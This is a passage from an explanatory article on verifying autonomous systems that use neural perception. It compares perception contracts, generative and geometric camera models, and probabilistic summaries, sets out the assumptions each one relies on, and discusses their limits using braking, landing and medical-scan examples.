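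*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses the dependence between perception errors by building a separate summary for each environmental condition. For a run that takes place entirely in fog, the analysis then uses the fog summary at every step instead of an average over all weather. Errors within one condition can still depend on each other for other reasons.

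A summary can also overstate the probability of safety because it divides continuous positions into a few states or uses too little data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) therefore aims to build the perception model so that the computed probability is never higher than the real one.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, deriving the weakest assumptions about perception under which a system meets its requirement. Li and colleagues point out that these assumptions do not depend on the actual network, whereas perception contracts use data about the network's errors. An engineer could therefore derive the assumptions before training a network, but might find that no available network meets them.

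### Comparing the assumptions

The methods replace the camera and network with different models, so their results depend on different assumptions.

| Method | Replacement for the camera and network | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional falsification | A perfect detector and an always-wrong one | Failures in simulation, but no proof | Generated pictures affect the network as real ones would |
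| Perception contract | A set of acceptable estimates for each state | A proof of safety | Every estimate stays within the contract |
| Generative model | A network that produces images | A proof for all images it can produce | The generator covers the real images |
| Geometric camera model | A formula for the image | A proof for all images the formula allows | The formula describes the real camera |
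| Probabilistic summary | Probabilities of estimates for each state | A probability of safety | The test images are representative, and errors do not depend on earlier ones |

An engineer can also combine methods by proving what can be proved and testing the rest. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool built on the scene-description language Scenic, supports this. On two example systems, it gave a stronger result than the same amount of testing alone, under some additional assumptions.

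*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, describes building and verifying one faithful model of a complete system with learned components as generally intractable. It therefore recommends contracts for the individual components, but adds that these are not enough if information changes meaning as it passes between components. For example, if a detector reports the distance from the camera and the braking system treats it as the distance from the bumper, the car could stop two metres too far forward even though each component meets its contract.

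### Limits of the approach

The main advantage of starting from the system is that errors are judged by their consequences. In the braking example, overestimating the distance by 10 metres is harmless at 50 metres but causes a violation at 15 metres.

But the requirement on the network then depends on the rest of the system. If the car travels at 15 metres per second instead of 10, it needs 22.5 metres to stop and must start braking more than 27.5 metres from the obstacle. Braking at an estimated 20 metres then fails even with perfect perception. Engineers have to derive the contract again after any change to the speed, the brakes or the controller.

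They also need a model of the environment. The braking example assumes a stationary obstacle. If a pedestrian may step into the road 8 metres ahead, no detector can prevent a violation, so the model has to limit how suddenly obstacles can appear. The landing contract covers light and sun angle but not snow on the runway. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the most important factors, and any factor the experts overlook is missing from both the model and the tests.

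Conformance is still a statement about images, so part of the original problem remains. Testing conformance is easier than specifying correct perception, because a test needs only the vehicle's true position, which a simulator or an accurate positioning system can provide. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measured share may no longer hold if conditions change after deployment.

Finally, some perception tasks are not part of a system with a clear requirement. A network that sorts holiday photographs or describes pictures for blind users has no such requirement, such as a minimum distance, from which to derive an acceptable error. A hospital could require that a network for reading scans never lead to a missed tumour, but the system would then include the doctor who reads the network's output, and nobody has equations for how the doctor will react to it.
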